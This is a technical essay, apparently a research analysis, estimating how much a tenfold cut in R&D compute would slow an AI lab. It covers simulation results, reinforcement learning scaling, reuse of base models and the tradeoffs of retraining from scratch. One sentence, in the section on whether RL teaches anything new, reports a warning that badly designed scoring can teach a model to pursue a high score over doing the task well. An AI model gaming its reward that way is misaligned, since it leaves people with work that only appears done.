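Analysts have also used this relationship to estimate how much adding compute speeds up progress. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines an AI Futures Project proposal in which countries pause software progress while their stock of chips keeps growing. The essay uses the project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, which matches F^0.7. If compute grew a hundredfold before the deal collapsed, the explosion would be 25 times faster, and after another hundredfold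 increase, about 600 times faster.

One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that compute is not the only input to progress and that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If a trial takes a week to show a result, a lab can't see the result sooner by buying more chips. This is a good reason to distrust the 600. After a cut, the same point works in the lab's favour, because a fixed wait doesn't get longer when the lab has fewer chips. An estimate becomes less reliable as the analyst applies one elasticity over a wider range, and even a tenfold range is wide by the standards of the available evidence.

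### Simulations with the AI Futures Model

The sixfold slowdown mentioned at the outset comes from simulations run in 2026 with a modified version of the AI Futures Model. The modified version uses E' = T·S, whereas the standard version multiplies the stock. The modellers ran it many times with different plausible inputs. For a tenfold cut in R&D compute, the median slowdown factor was about 6, and 80% of results fell between 3.5 and 8.

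That result applies to a cut at about the time of the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone at which AI fully automates software engineering. For a cut two years before the milestone, the median was about 5. The difference is probably because human researchers do more of the work at that stage, and the lab keeps them when it loses chips. With every input at its median, the factor stayed between 5.2 and about 6 whatever the lab's level of capability at the time of the cut. This supports the formula, in which N doesn't depend on the level of capability.

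The formula also shows how much disagreement about research the 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 contains. If b is 1, a slowdown of 6 means that research effort falls by a factor of 3.6, and the ends of the interval correspond to falls by factors of about 1.2 and 6.4. At the low end, losing nine tenths of its chips would barely slow a lab's research, while at the high end research would slow nearly in proportion to compute. These figures are rough because b also varies in the simulations.

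Most of the uncertainty in the simulations comes from the current rate of software progress, which doesn't appear in the formula but affects the estimate of b. Suppose one lab's research effort and software efficiency have both doubled every year. Improvements must then be getting harder in proportion to the progress already made, so b is 1. If the same growth in effort has produced tenfold gains every year at a second lab, improvements are getting harder much more slowly there, and b is only 0.3. With k = 2.5, a tenfold compute cut slows the first lab by a factor of 5 and the second by 3.4. The second most important input is the elasticity of software progress to experiment compute, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers. Whether either input deserves much confidence depends on how research works, and choosing between the three ways of counting does not settle it.

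### How the assumptions affect the estimate

These simulations compare a lab that loses nine tenths of its compute with a baseline lab whose compute and staff stop growing at the same moment. The slowdown factor would be higher than 6 if the baseline lab's compute kept growing. A run of the standard AI Futures Model with one forecaster's inputs suggests how much the freeze alone might slow progress. Stopping the growth of experiment and training compute at the start of 2027 moved the Automated Coder milestone from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 moved the milestone only to March 2031, about a year later than without the stop, because a halt in growth hardly affects the lab at first. Multiplying a factor from either run by 6 would be wrong, since the runs cover different periods and the standard model counts past training differently. But a date based on the sixfold estimate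 still has to account for the delay from frozen growth in some way.

The simulations also assume that the lab cuts experiments, AI research agents and final training runs by the same proportion. If the elasticities are constant, the best split of chips between training and research doesn't depend on how many chips the lab has. A lab that already had the best split before the cut would therefore gain nothing by cutting one use less than the others.

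Actual labs don't divide their chips in the way the formula implies is best. With b = 1 and an elasticity of 0.4, 1% more training compute speeds up long-run progress by 0.5%, and 1% more research compute speeds it up by only 0.2%. A lab with those returns would progress fastest with about 70% of its R&D compute in final training runs, but OpenAI's share in 2024 was about 10%. A stronger response of research to compute can't fully explain the gap, because even if a tenfold cut slowed research tenfold, the best share at b = 1 would be 50%. A low difficulty exponent could explain it. At b = 0.1, the best share is 20%, and a tenfold cut slows long-run progress by a factor of 2.8 instead of 5.

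This is weak evidence for such a low b. Labs have products to ship and rivals to watch, so they don't set budgets to maximise progress in the distant future. Some of what accountants class as development may also end up in the released model, which would put the true share of training above 10%. Still, the mismatch is a reason to treat b = 1 as an illustration rather than an established value.

If each better model speeds up work on the next, a constant slowdown factor delays the earlier improvements most. Suppose three successive improvements would take a lab with its full compute 12, 6 and 3 months. A fivefold slowdown adds 48 months to the first, 24 to the second and 12 to the third. The AI Futures Project says its own proposal to hold capabilities R&D to a constant share of compute would likewise add most of the extra time at relatively low levels of capability. The group would prefer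 the extra time later, when it expects both the risks and the help available from AI to be greater.

The equation E' = T·S also treats AI progress as one continuous training run that the lab can always extend. If an improvement required a new model architecture, the lab would have to rebuild its total from zero with a tenth of the training compute. The modellers therefore expect a real tenfold cut to slow a lab somewhat more than they estimate, by an amount that depends on how often the lab has to restart.

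The equation also uses a single software efficiency for all training, which could make the estimate too high or too low. It treats a unit of computation as adding the same amount whether the lab uses it for pretraining or for RL on a finished model. If RL on the saved model yields more per unit than the lab's previous average, the lab can shift its remaining chips to RL, and progress will fall by less than tenfold on the first day. But if the returns to RL shrink quickly on an unchanged base model, the lab will recover more slowly than the equation predicts.

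## Estimating what further reinforcement learning adds to an existing model

How much a lab can gain by training its saved model further depends on how much reinforcement learning (RL) can improve one base model and how much compute that takes. Between March 2023 and December 2025, OpenAI's models became far better at difficult work while its base models hardly improved at predicting text, so further training can evidently improve a base model a great deal. But OpenAI kept increasing its RL compute over that period, which a lab that has lost nine tenths of its chips can't do.

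### Better models on nearly the same base

The evidence comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki published measurements of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. To measure perplexity, a lab runs a model on text outside its training data. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The log-perplexity, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the whole text. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%.

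Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's version seems close to Epoch's, since both give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130.

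| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37.2% | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits RL with much of this gain. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

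GPT-5.2 (December 2025) also has about the same loss as GPT-4 (March 2023). In METR's tests, GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a programmer 4 minutes. Lee puts this time horizon at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6 hours for GPT-5.2, so the horizon of OpenAI's models grew about ninetyfold in 33 months. METR's recent estimates are very noisy (the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours), but even a 2-hour horizon for GPT-5.2 would be a thirtyfold gain.

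OpenAI reused its base model partly because it was short of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Following the old trend, in which each pretraining run was a hundred times larger than the last, would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and OpenAI also needed chips for customers and experiments. Researchers had also found that RL improved performance more per unit of compute than pretraining did. A lab after a cut would be even shorter of chips, but it might no longer gain as much from each unit of compute spent on RL.

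### How much the perplexity series proves

OpenAI's figures might understate the improvement in pretraining. The company changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens hold 5% more text on average and OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would then be more than half as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The change doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, because all three use the same tokenizer.

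The test text is also narrow. Pachocki used OpenAI's own codebase, and the company acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. A base model could improve at law or biology without its loss on this code falling. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text, since some of what programmers write is unpredictable. Pachocki expects a small reduction in loss to matter more as models approach that limit.

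A similar loss does not prove that a lab reused the same weights. SemiAnalysis reports that the GPT-5 series was developed from GPT-4o, but *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* quotes OpenAI as crediting GPT-5.2 to improvements "across the board, including in pretraining". The cleanest evidence for reuse is therefore the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3, since better base models may account for some of the ninetyfold growth in time horizon.

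PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports two more objections. Researchers at Google DeepMind point out that a low loss does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says scores from different labs are not directly comparable. Both are problems for OpenAI's proposal to base shared limits on perplexity, but they matter less for comparing one company's models.

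Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. GPT-4.5, for example, scored 10 points above GPT-4o because of its larger pretraining run, without any training in long reasoning, but 12 points below o3. These scores understate the value of the better base model, because OpenAI could also have trained GPT-4.5 in long reasoning.

Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's latest models have losses below 0.8. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Other things about the models changed too, so the better base model may not be the only cause. Still, a lab that had stayed with a base model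 with a loss of 0.90 might have missed those results however much RL it did.

### How RL gains grow with compute

Pretraining researchers can predict the loss of a large run from small ones, and until recently nobody could do this for RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to find a rule. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems and kept another 1,000 aside. After every 100 training steps, the model tried each of the 1,000 problems 16 times, and the researchers recorded the share of correct answers. The results follow an S-shaped curve:

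R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the starting success rate. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In some of the comparisons, B was close to 2, which gives the following shares of the total gain.

| RL compute, as a multiple of M | Share of total gain if B = 2 | Share if B = 1 |
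|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% |
| 10 | 99% | 91% |

The effect of a tenfold cut depends on where on this curve the lab had planned to stop. With B at 2, a lab that had planned to use ten times M gets half of the possible gain instead of nearly all of it. A lab that had planned to use only M gets almost none of the gain, and a lab that had planned to use a hundred times M still gets nearly all of it.

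The researchers fitted the rule to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Their best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, with a margin of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Such forecasts help a lab with few chips because it can abandon a poor recipe halfway through a trial. The trials can't be too short, though, since some methods that looked better with little compute turned out worse with a lot.

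The ceiling applies to one model, one set of tasks and one recipe, and a lab can change any of these. Some changes need little extra compute. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Other changes need more compute before they help. Allowing attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling, and so did updating the model on more problems at a time. Smaller batches may appeal to a lab with few chips because the model learns faster at first, but in these runs it stopped improving on other tests even while its success rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

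Of the four things the researchers scaled, model size helped most. Using a sixth of the RL compute, Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters at a time and has many more in total, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training (2024)*, a survey since updated, also describes model size as the most effective of the four. The same RL compute therefore achieves more on a stronger base model, and the lab in the example is better off continuing from its best model than from a smaller one that would be cheaper to run.

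A base model may still improve with more reinforcement learning after its curve flattens. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same problems, but a frontier lab can write harder tasks or move to a new field, where performance would follow a new curve. The study also covers small models and mostly mathematics, so its numbers don't apply to a frontier model, though the levelling off probably does.

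### Whether RL teaches anything new

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things the base model could sometimes do. If it only improves reliability, a lab that keeps applying RL to the same base model will eventually stop seeing gains.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL improves reliability, based on tests that gave base models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that succeeds 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The RL-trained models did better than their base models on a single attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more of the problems. RL seemed to have made the model more likely to produce solutions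 it could already find, and to have lost a few others.

ProRL, also from 2025, replied that most RL runs had been too short to show anything new. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using several techniques to keep the training stable. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, the model found solution strategies that its base model did not have and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks.

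The two findings are easier to reconcile given how RL learns. Khatri and colleagues gave each problem 16 attempts per step. When all 16 fail, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 15%. If it succeeds one time in 10,000, the chance is below 0.2%. RL therefore needs some successes to start from, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones until the model begins to learn from those too. Over a long training run, this could take the model well beyond what anyone would have found by sampling the base model.

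For a lab with limited compute, whether an ability is new or old matters less than how much compute it takes to find the first successes. If each attempt uses 10,000 tokens, a task that the model solves once in 100 tries takes a million tokens per success, and one that it solves once in a million tries takes 10 billion. After a tenfold cut in compute, the lab can run only a tenth as many attempts, so it can no longer train on tasks for which it previously had barely enough compute. A better base model would solve those tasks more often, so the lab could train on them again.

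The dispute also mostly concerns maths and programming, where Epoch AI found the recent acceleration. A model's work is harder to score reliably in other fields, and Kaplan warns that a badly designed scoring system can teach a model to pursue a high score rather than do the task well, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

A model trained with RL usually writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and every token takes compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in October 2025 that most of the benefit of RL comes from this extra thinking. In one of his examples, RL improved a model's answers somewhat at a fixed length, but more of the improvement came from enabling the model to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

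Ord also used charts that OpenAI published for o1 to compare compute spent on RL with compute spent on reasoning at the time of use. A hundredfold increase in reasoning raised the success rate on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On these figures, a lab needs about 10 times as much RL to get the same benefit as letting the model reason for 3 times as long.

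Models learn slowly from RL because each attempt gives them little information. A text of 10,000 tokens gives a model 10,000 predictions to correct in pretraining, while an RL attempt of the same length may give it a single score. Labs could tolerate this while RL added only a tiny amount to a model's training compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. Once the two use equal compute, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's RL had already reached that point. Ord concluded that the gains RL could give for little extra compute were nearly over and that progress would slow.

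Progress has not slowed. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 Pro scores 150.3 and GPT-5.2 Pro, released two months later, scores 155.1. Both use extra compute for reasoning, and the base model's loss was still close to GPT-4's, so neither a switch to longer reasoning nor a large jump in pretraining explains the difference. Anthropic's models improved even faster in 2026, and Kaplan's reply repeats a disclosure that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, far below outside estimates. Better methods evidently account for much of the improvement. Ord's figures describe the effect of adding compute to a given method, but a lab can also change methods.

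Some direct evidence also suggests that RL does more than lengthen the reasoning. Khatri and colleagues limited the reasoning to 12,288 tokens in most of their experiments, and the success rate still rose substantially. This only partly answers Ord, because a model can learn during training to use more of the tokens it is allowed.

Ord's distinction still matters after a cut, because RL training uses compute once, while longer reasoning uses more compute on every task. If the lab's research agents think three times as long about each task, the same chips complete a third as many tasks. That is worthwhile for a few difficult problems but not for routine coding. Longer reasoning also increases the compute needed for further RL, since most of that compute already goes to generating the attempts.

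### What the lab can afford after the cut

A first round of RL can take little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 100,000 H800 chip-hours for RL, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $200,000. The example lab's 87,000 H100-equivalents after the cut provide that many chip-hours in about 70 minutes.

In practice, the run would take much longer than 70 minutes, because the model has to finish a batch of attempts before it can learn from them, and extra chips do little to shorten the longest attempt. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 steps. At five minutes a step, that would take 26 days on any number of chips. If each task takes an agent hours, even a few hundred steps take weeks. A cut in compute doesn't lengthen these waits, so it slows small RL runs much less than tenfold.

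Frontier labs now use far more RL, though they rarely publish the amounts. The upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, 10^26 operations, allows a rough estimate. If a model took that many and half went to RL, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, the RL took 5 × 10^25. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and Denain and Wu assume that RL runs at 5% to 20% of that speed. At 10%, the RL would need about 140 million chip-hours, which is 1,400 times as much as DeepSeek used and would cost about $280 million at the same price per chip-hour. Kaplan says that many of the models took much less than 10^26 operations, so 14 million chip-hours is also plausible.

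To turn chip-hours into progress, one needs to know what a given increase in RL is worth. Khatri and colleagues say that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and the capability score rose by 6.5 points. If every tenfold increase adds 6.5 points, then

points gained = 6.5 × log₁₀(1 + new RL / past RL)

where past RL is the amount already in the saved model. The next table shows what a year of RL would add under this rule, in months of progress at 14 points a year. The lab uses either a tenth of its R&D compute for RL, which is about the share that OpenAI gave to all its final training runs in 2024, or half.

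| RL already in the model | No cut, a tenth of chips on RL | After the cut, a tenth of chips | After the cut, half of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million chip-hours | 9.7 months | 4.5 months | 8.1 months |
| 140 million chip-hours | 4.5 months | 1.1 months | 3.2 months |

A lab whose model has had little RL loses about half of this progress to the cut and can recover most of the loss by moving chips from research to RL. A lab that has already done a lot of RL loses three quarters, and with a tenth of its remaining chips it would need almost two years to double the RL in its model.

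Better methods count as additional compute in this calculation, just as they do when one adds up new training at its current efficiency. If the lab makes its RL three times as efficient, one should multiply the new RL compute by three before dividing. The lab that has already used 140 million chip-hours would then gain 2.3 months instead of 1.1 from a year on a tenth of its chips.

As a rule of thumb, a lab gains months of progress by continuing from its saved model as long as it can at least double the model's effective RL in the period that matters. Doubling it adds 1.7 months of progress, and a tenfold increase adds 5.6. An increase of only 30% adds less than three weeks. These values come from a single pair of models, o1 and o3, and are probably too high for RL compute alone, because OpenAI also improved its methods between the two and because the increase in RL was more than tenfold.

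The rule leaves out the compute used for development. The Olmo 3 team used eleven GPU-hours on RL trials for each one in a final run. At that ratio, a lab that did only RL could put at most 8% of its chips into the final run. Khatri and colleagues used only about three GPU-hours on everything else for each one in their longest run, but their recipe combined methods that other groups had already developed.

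When more RL would take too much compute, a lab can have its model reason for longer instead. Ord estimates that ten times as much RL improves a model as much as tripling the length of its reasoning. If a lab's research agents keep 30,000 chips busy, tripling their reasoning without losing any output would take another 60,000 chips for as long as the agents run. If the model has had 14 million chip-hours of RL, a tenfold increase would take another 126 million, which the extra chips would use in three months. More RL therefore takes less compute if the lab plans to use the model for longer than that. If the model has already had 140 million chip-hours, more RL would take 2.4 years to save compute, and by then the lab may well have replaced the model.

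A lab can also test whether RL can still improve its base model. It can keep a set of hard tasks out of the training data and record how often the model solves each one in a few hundred attempts. If the model occasionally solves some of them, RL has successes to reinforce, and more compute or a better training recipe should help. If the model still never solves most of them after training on easier versions, the lab would need a better base model to make further gains.

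## Judging when a model must be retrained from scratch

The estimates so far assume that a lab can always get a better base model by training its old weights further. If it has to start again from random weights, it must rebuild its effective compute from zero with far fewer chips.

The example lab could still retrain a model from scratch. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. The lab's 87,000 H100-equivalents, running at a quarter of full speed, could do 10^26 operations of pretraining in 53 days if the lab stopped everything else. With a tenth of those chips, it would need about 17 months. Before the cut, a tenth of its R&D compute could have done the same work in 53 days. How much restarts affect the slowdown depends on how often the lab has to restart and how much of the old training it can carry over.

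### What forces a restart

Weights fit only the network in which the lab trained them, so the lab may be unable to reuse them in a new architecture, meaning a different arrangement of the calculations inside the model. Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) points out that an old architecture may learn more slowly than a newer one, so a lab that keeps reusing its weights may get only part of the benefit of later discoveries.

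A larger model has more weights than the old model's file contains. A new tokenizer produces different tokens, but the old model learned a separate set of numbers for each old token. A new mix of training data leaves the weights usable, but the model may forget old material as it learns the new material.

Better data is the easiest of these changes to apply to an existing model. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that most of the improvement in pretraining comes from better data. If so, a lab can get most of that improvement without retraining from scratch, as long as it can still find or generate good new data.

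### Whether trained weights stop learning

A lab might also have to restart because its weights no longer respond well to training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was 2% to 3% worse on several tests, about level with a version trained on only 1.5 trillion. They also added random noise to the weights of small models, and the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer.

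*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces the problem to the end of pretraining, when labs shrink the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. As a result, small changes to the model's weights do a lot of harm. In tests on four models with a billion weights each, fine-tuning in smaller steps preserved more of the original abilities.

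A lab can also repair some of the fragility. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) took a billion-weight model trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, using a method that steers training toward weights that tolerate small changes. The model then forgot 31% less during fine-tuning on mathematics than one given the usual late training. Although the method roughly doubles the compute per step, the extra training takes only about 2.5% of the original compute.

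A lab that wants to avoid retraining from scratch has to start earlier, during pretraining. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, the setting that controls how strongly each training step pulls the weights towards zero. Models of up to 4 billion weights learned more from fine-tuning when weight decay was higher than usual, in some cases even though their pretraining loss was worse. A lab that expects a cut could therefore accept a slightly worse base model if it can keep improving that model for longer.

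These four studies mostly concern what a model loses when a lab fine-tunes it. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a model becomes slower to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how fast its loss fell.

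At first, practice on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got slower at learning it, the smallest almost at once and one with 83 million weights after the seventh cycle. Three small models that trained on all eight languages mixed together also got slower at learning, so abrupt changes of data are not the only cause. The researchers found inactive units and other damage, but no single kind explained the decline in every model.

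The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins followed the rule

blocks = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × (number of weights)^0.83

For a model with a billion weights, this rule gives 1.8 trillion tokens, which roughly agrees with the trouble that Springer and colleagues saw in OLMo-1B. For 7 billion weights it gives about 9 trillion, which fits their finding of no decline in a model of that size at 3 trillion. For 100 billion weights it gives about 80 trillion, more than five times the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3, but this figure is little more than a guess because it extends the rule to models 300 times larger than any in the experiment. The declines were small, and nothing here suggests that a frontier model is about to wear out. However, the experiments used prediction and fine-tuning, so they do not show whether years of RL would wear out a model's weights.

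### Continuing and enlarging a trained model

If the lab can keep the architecture, it can continue pretraining on new data, though the simplest way of doing this may save little. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025), resuming from an old model without other changes took about as long as starting over, while a modified training process reached the same accuracy with 2.7 times less computation. For language models, the usual method is to raise the learning rate again and mix in some old data, which is known as replay. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes models with 405 million and 10 billion weights that learned from new text this way and performed almost as well as before on the old text.

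In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested continued pretraining by updating a model with 3 billion weights on 114 successive snapshots of the web, from 2013 to 2024. They compared it with seven models trained from scratch, one roughly every two years. The updated model nearly matched the retrained series while using 2.6 times less compute in total, as long as about half of each update was replayed older data. Without replay, the model lost much of what it had learned from older material. Continued pretraining can also add ability. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) raised the average accuracy of a 15-billion-weight model 9% above what more training on its old data achieved.

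A lab that wants a larger model can enlarge the one it has by copying parts of it. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) expanded a model from 17 billion to 70 billion weights by duplicating its layers and its experts, which are sub-networks that each handle some of the tokens. The enlarged model was 10.6% more accurate than a 70-billion-weight model that they trained from scratch with the same additional compute. In smaller experiments that also counted the compute used to train the original model, enlarging did about as well as starting from scratch or slightly better, so the original training had kept roughly its full value.

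Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, are less encouraging. In more than 450 training runs on small models, they found that the loss after a second stage of training follows

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, E here is the lowest loss the model could reach, and the other letters are positive constants. A larger D₁ gives the second stage a better start but also shrinks the exponent on D₂, so each further token helps less. With enough new training, a model trained from scratch overtakes the old one. The effect was stronger for enlarged models than for continued pretraining, and it persisted when the researchers continued from versions saved before the learning rate fell.

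The two findings are compatible, because a well-trained model can start ahead of a fresh one and still improve more slowly. After a tenfold cut, the lab can do little new training compared with what it has already done, so the better start matters more than the slower improvement. At a lab with plenty of chips, a fresh model overtakes the old one much sooner.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, collect reported savings from enlargement that range from 20% to 76% of the compute for a full run. A lab that restarts can also save compute by training a shallow model first and adding layers during the run. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) estimates that this saves 26% of the training compute for a model with 3 billion weights and 22% for two smaller ones.

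### Using the old model as a teacher

Even when a new architecture cannot use the old weights, the old model can help train its replacement. It can generate training text, or it can be used more directly through distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the probabilities the old one assigns to each possible next token. A lab has full access to these probabilities for its own model, but seldom for a rival's.

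In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. The savings are larger in game-playing and similar RL tasks. One student agent that learned from several expert agents needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch. Another group's agents, which reused earlier work, needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the previous agent, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

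For a lab that wants to make progress, the smaller saving is the relevant one, because a teacher is most useful while the student is catching up. Running the teacher also takes compute. If the two models are the same size, running the teacher on every training token adds about a third to the training compute, since running a model on a token takes about a third as much compute as training it on that token.

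### OpenAI Five

OpenAI ran a large comparison of old and new weights in 2018 and 2019, using a system that played the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team trained one set of about 159 million weights for ten months while changing the network, the training process and the parts of the game the system could handle. The game itself also changed. The team performed what they called surgery more than twenty times, altering the weights so that the system kept its skill and could continue training after each change. The resulting system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in April 2019.

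The team then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch in the final setup.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One set, with over twenty surgeries | New |
| Time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

Rerun used about a fifth as much compute as the original training and played better, so a unit of compute in the original training was worth at most about a fifth of a unit in the final setup. The equation E' = T·S allows for this because it counts training at the efficiency of its time. But it leaves out another problem the team found. The old weights levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached, and they had begun to hold back new training.

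This does not mean that OpenAI should have restarted sooner, because Rerun depended on what the team had learned along the way, and Berner and colleagues calculate that training from scratch after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months. A cut in compute strengthens the case for continuing to train the existing model. OpenAI Five used about 77 petaflop/s-days a month, and at a tenth of that rate Rerun would have taken 19 months. The example is also favourable to restarting, since some of the original compute went into learning versions of the game that no longer existed.

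### How long a restart takes after a tenfold cut

The time a restart needs to match the old best model is

restart time = 10 × D / s

D is how long the old model's training would take at the lab's rate before the cut, and s is how many times more efficient the lab's software has become since it trained that model.

| Old training to match | Same software (s = 1) | 3 times as efficient | 10 times as efficient |
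|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months at the old rate | 40 months | 13 months | 4 months |
| 12 months at the old rate | 120 months | 40 months | 12 months |

The first row is about right for a single large run like GPT-4.5's, and the second for a model that the lab has kept training. Using the old model as a teacher could cut these times by half or more, although the software improvement may already include some of that saving.

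Software might take years to become ten times as efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of past progress, ranging from just under threefold to fourfold a year. At threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes about two years, or more than five years if the cut slows research by a factor of 2.5. It takes two and a half years in the faster example used earlier, where software still improves 2.5-fold a year after the cut.

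A lab that has to restart may do best to delay the new run and do research first. In the faster example, a lab replacing a model that has had 12 months of training catches up after 120 months if it starts at once and keeps its methods fixed during the run. If it first spends 29 months on research, its software becomes about nine times as efficient and the run takes 13 months, so it catches up after 42 months. It can keep training the old model in the meantime, though that raises the level the new one has to match. A lab that can add new methods during a run has less reason to wait.

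A restart must do more than match the old model to be worthwhile, because the lab could have used the same chips to improve the old weights. If old weights gain a fraction β of what new weights gain from each unit of training, the new model overtakes the old one only after the time in the table divided by 1 − β. With 12 months of old training and software 10 times as efficient, this is 12 months if the old weights gain nothing from further training, 24 months if they gain half as much as new ones, and ten years if they gain 90% as much. A lab short of compute should therefore keep fairly poor weights rather than restart.

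Epoch AI concluded in 2023 that reusing old models brings little benefit, but this applies to labs whose compute is growing fast. When training budgets grow 4.2-fold a year, all past runs together add only about a third to the compute of the latest one, so reuse multiplies effective compute by at most 1.3. At growth of 1.3-fold a year, the same calculation gives 4.1. If a lab has 100 units of past training and can add only 10 in the next year, continuing gives it 11 times as much effective compute as restarting, assuming its methods haven't changed. If its methods have become three times as efficient, continuing still gives it 4.3 times as much.

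### Retraining when software improves quickly

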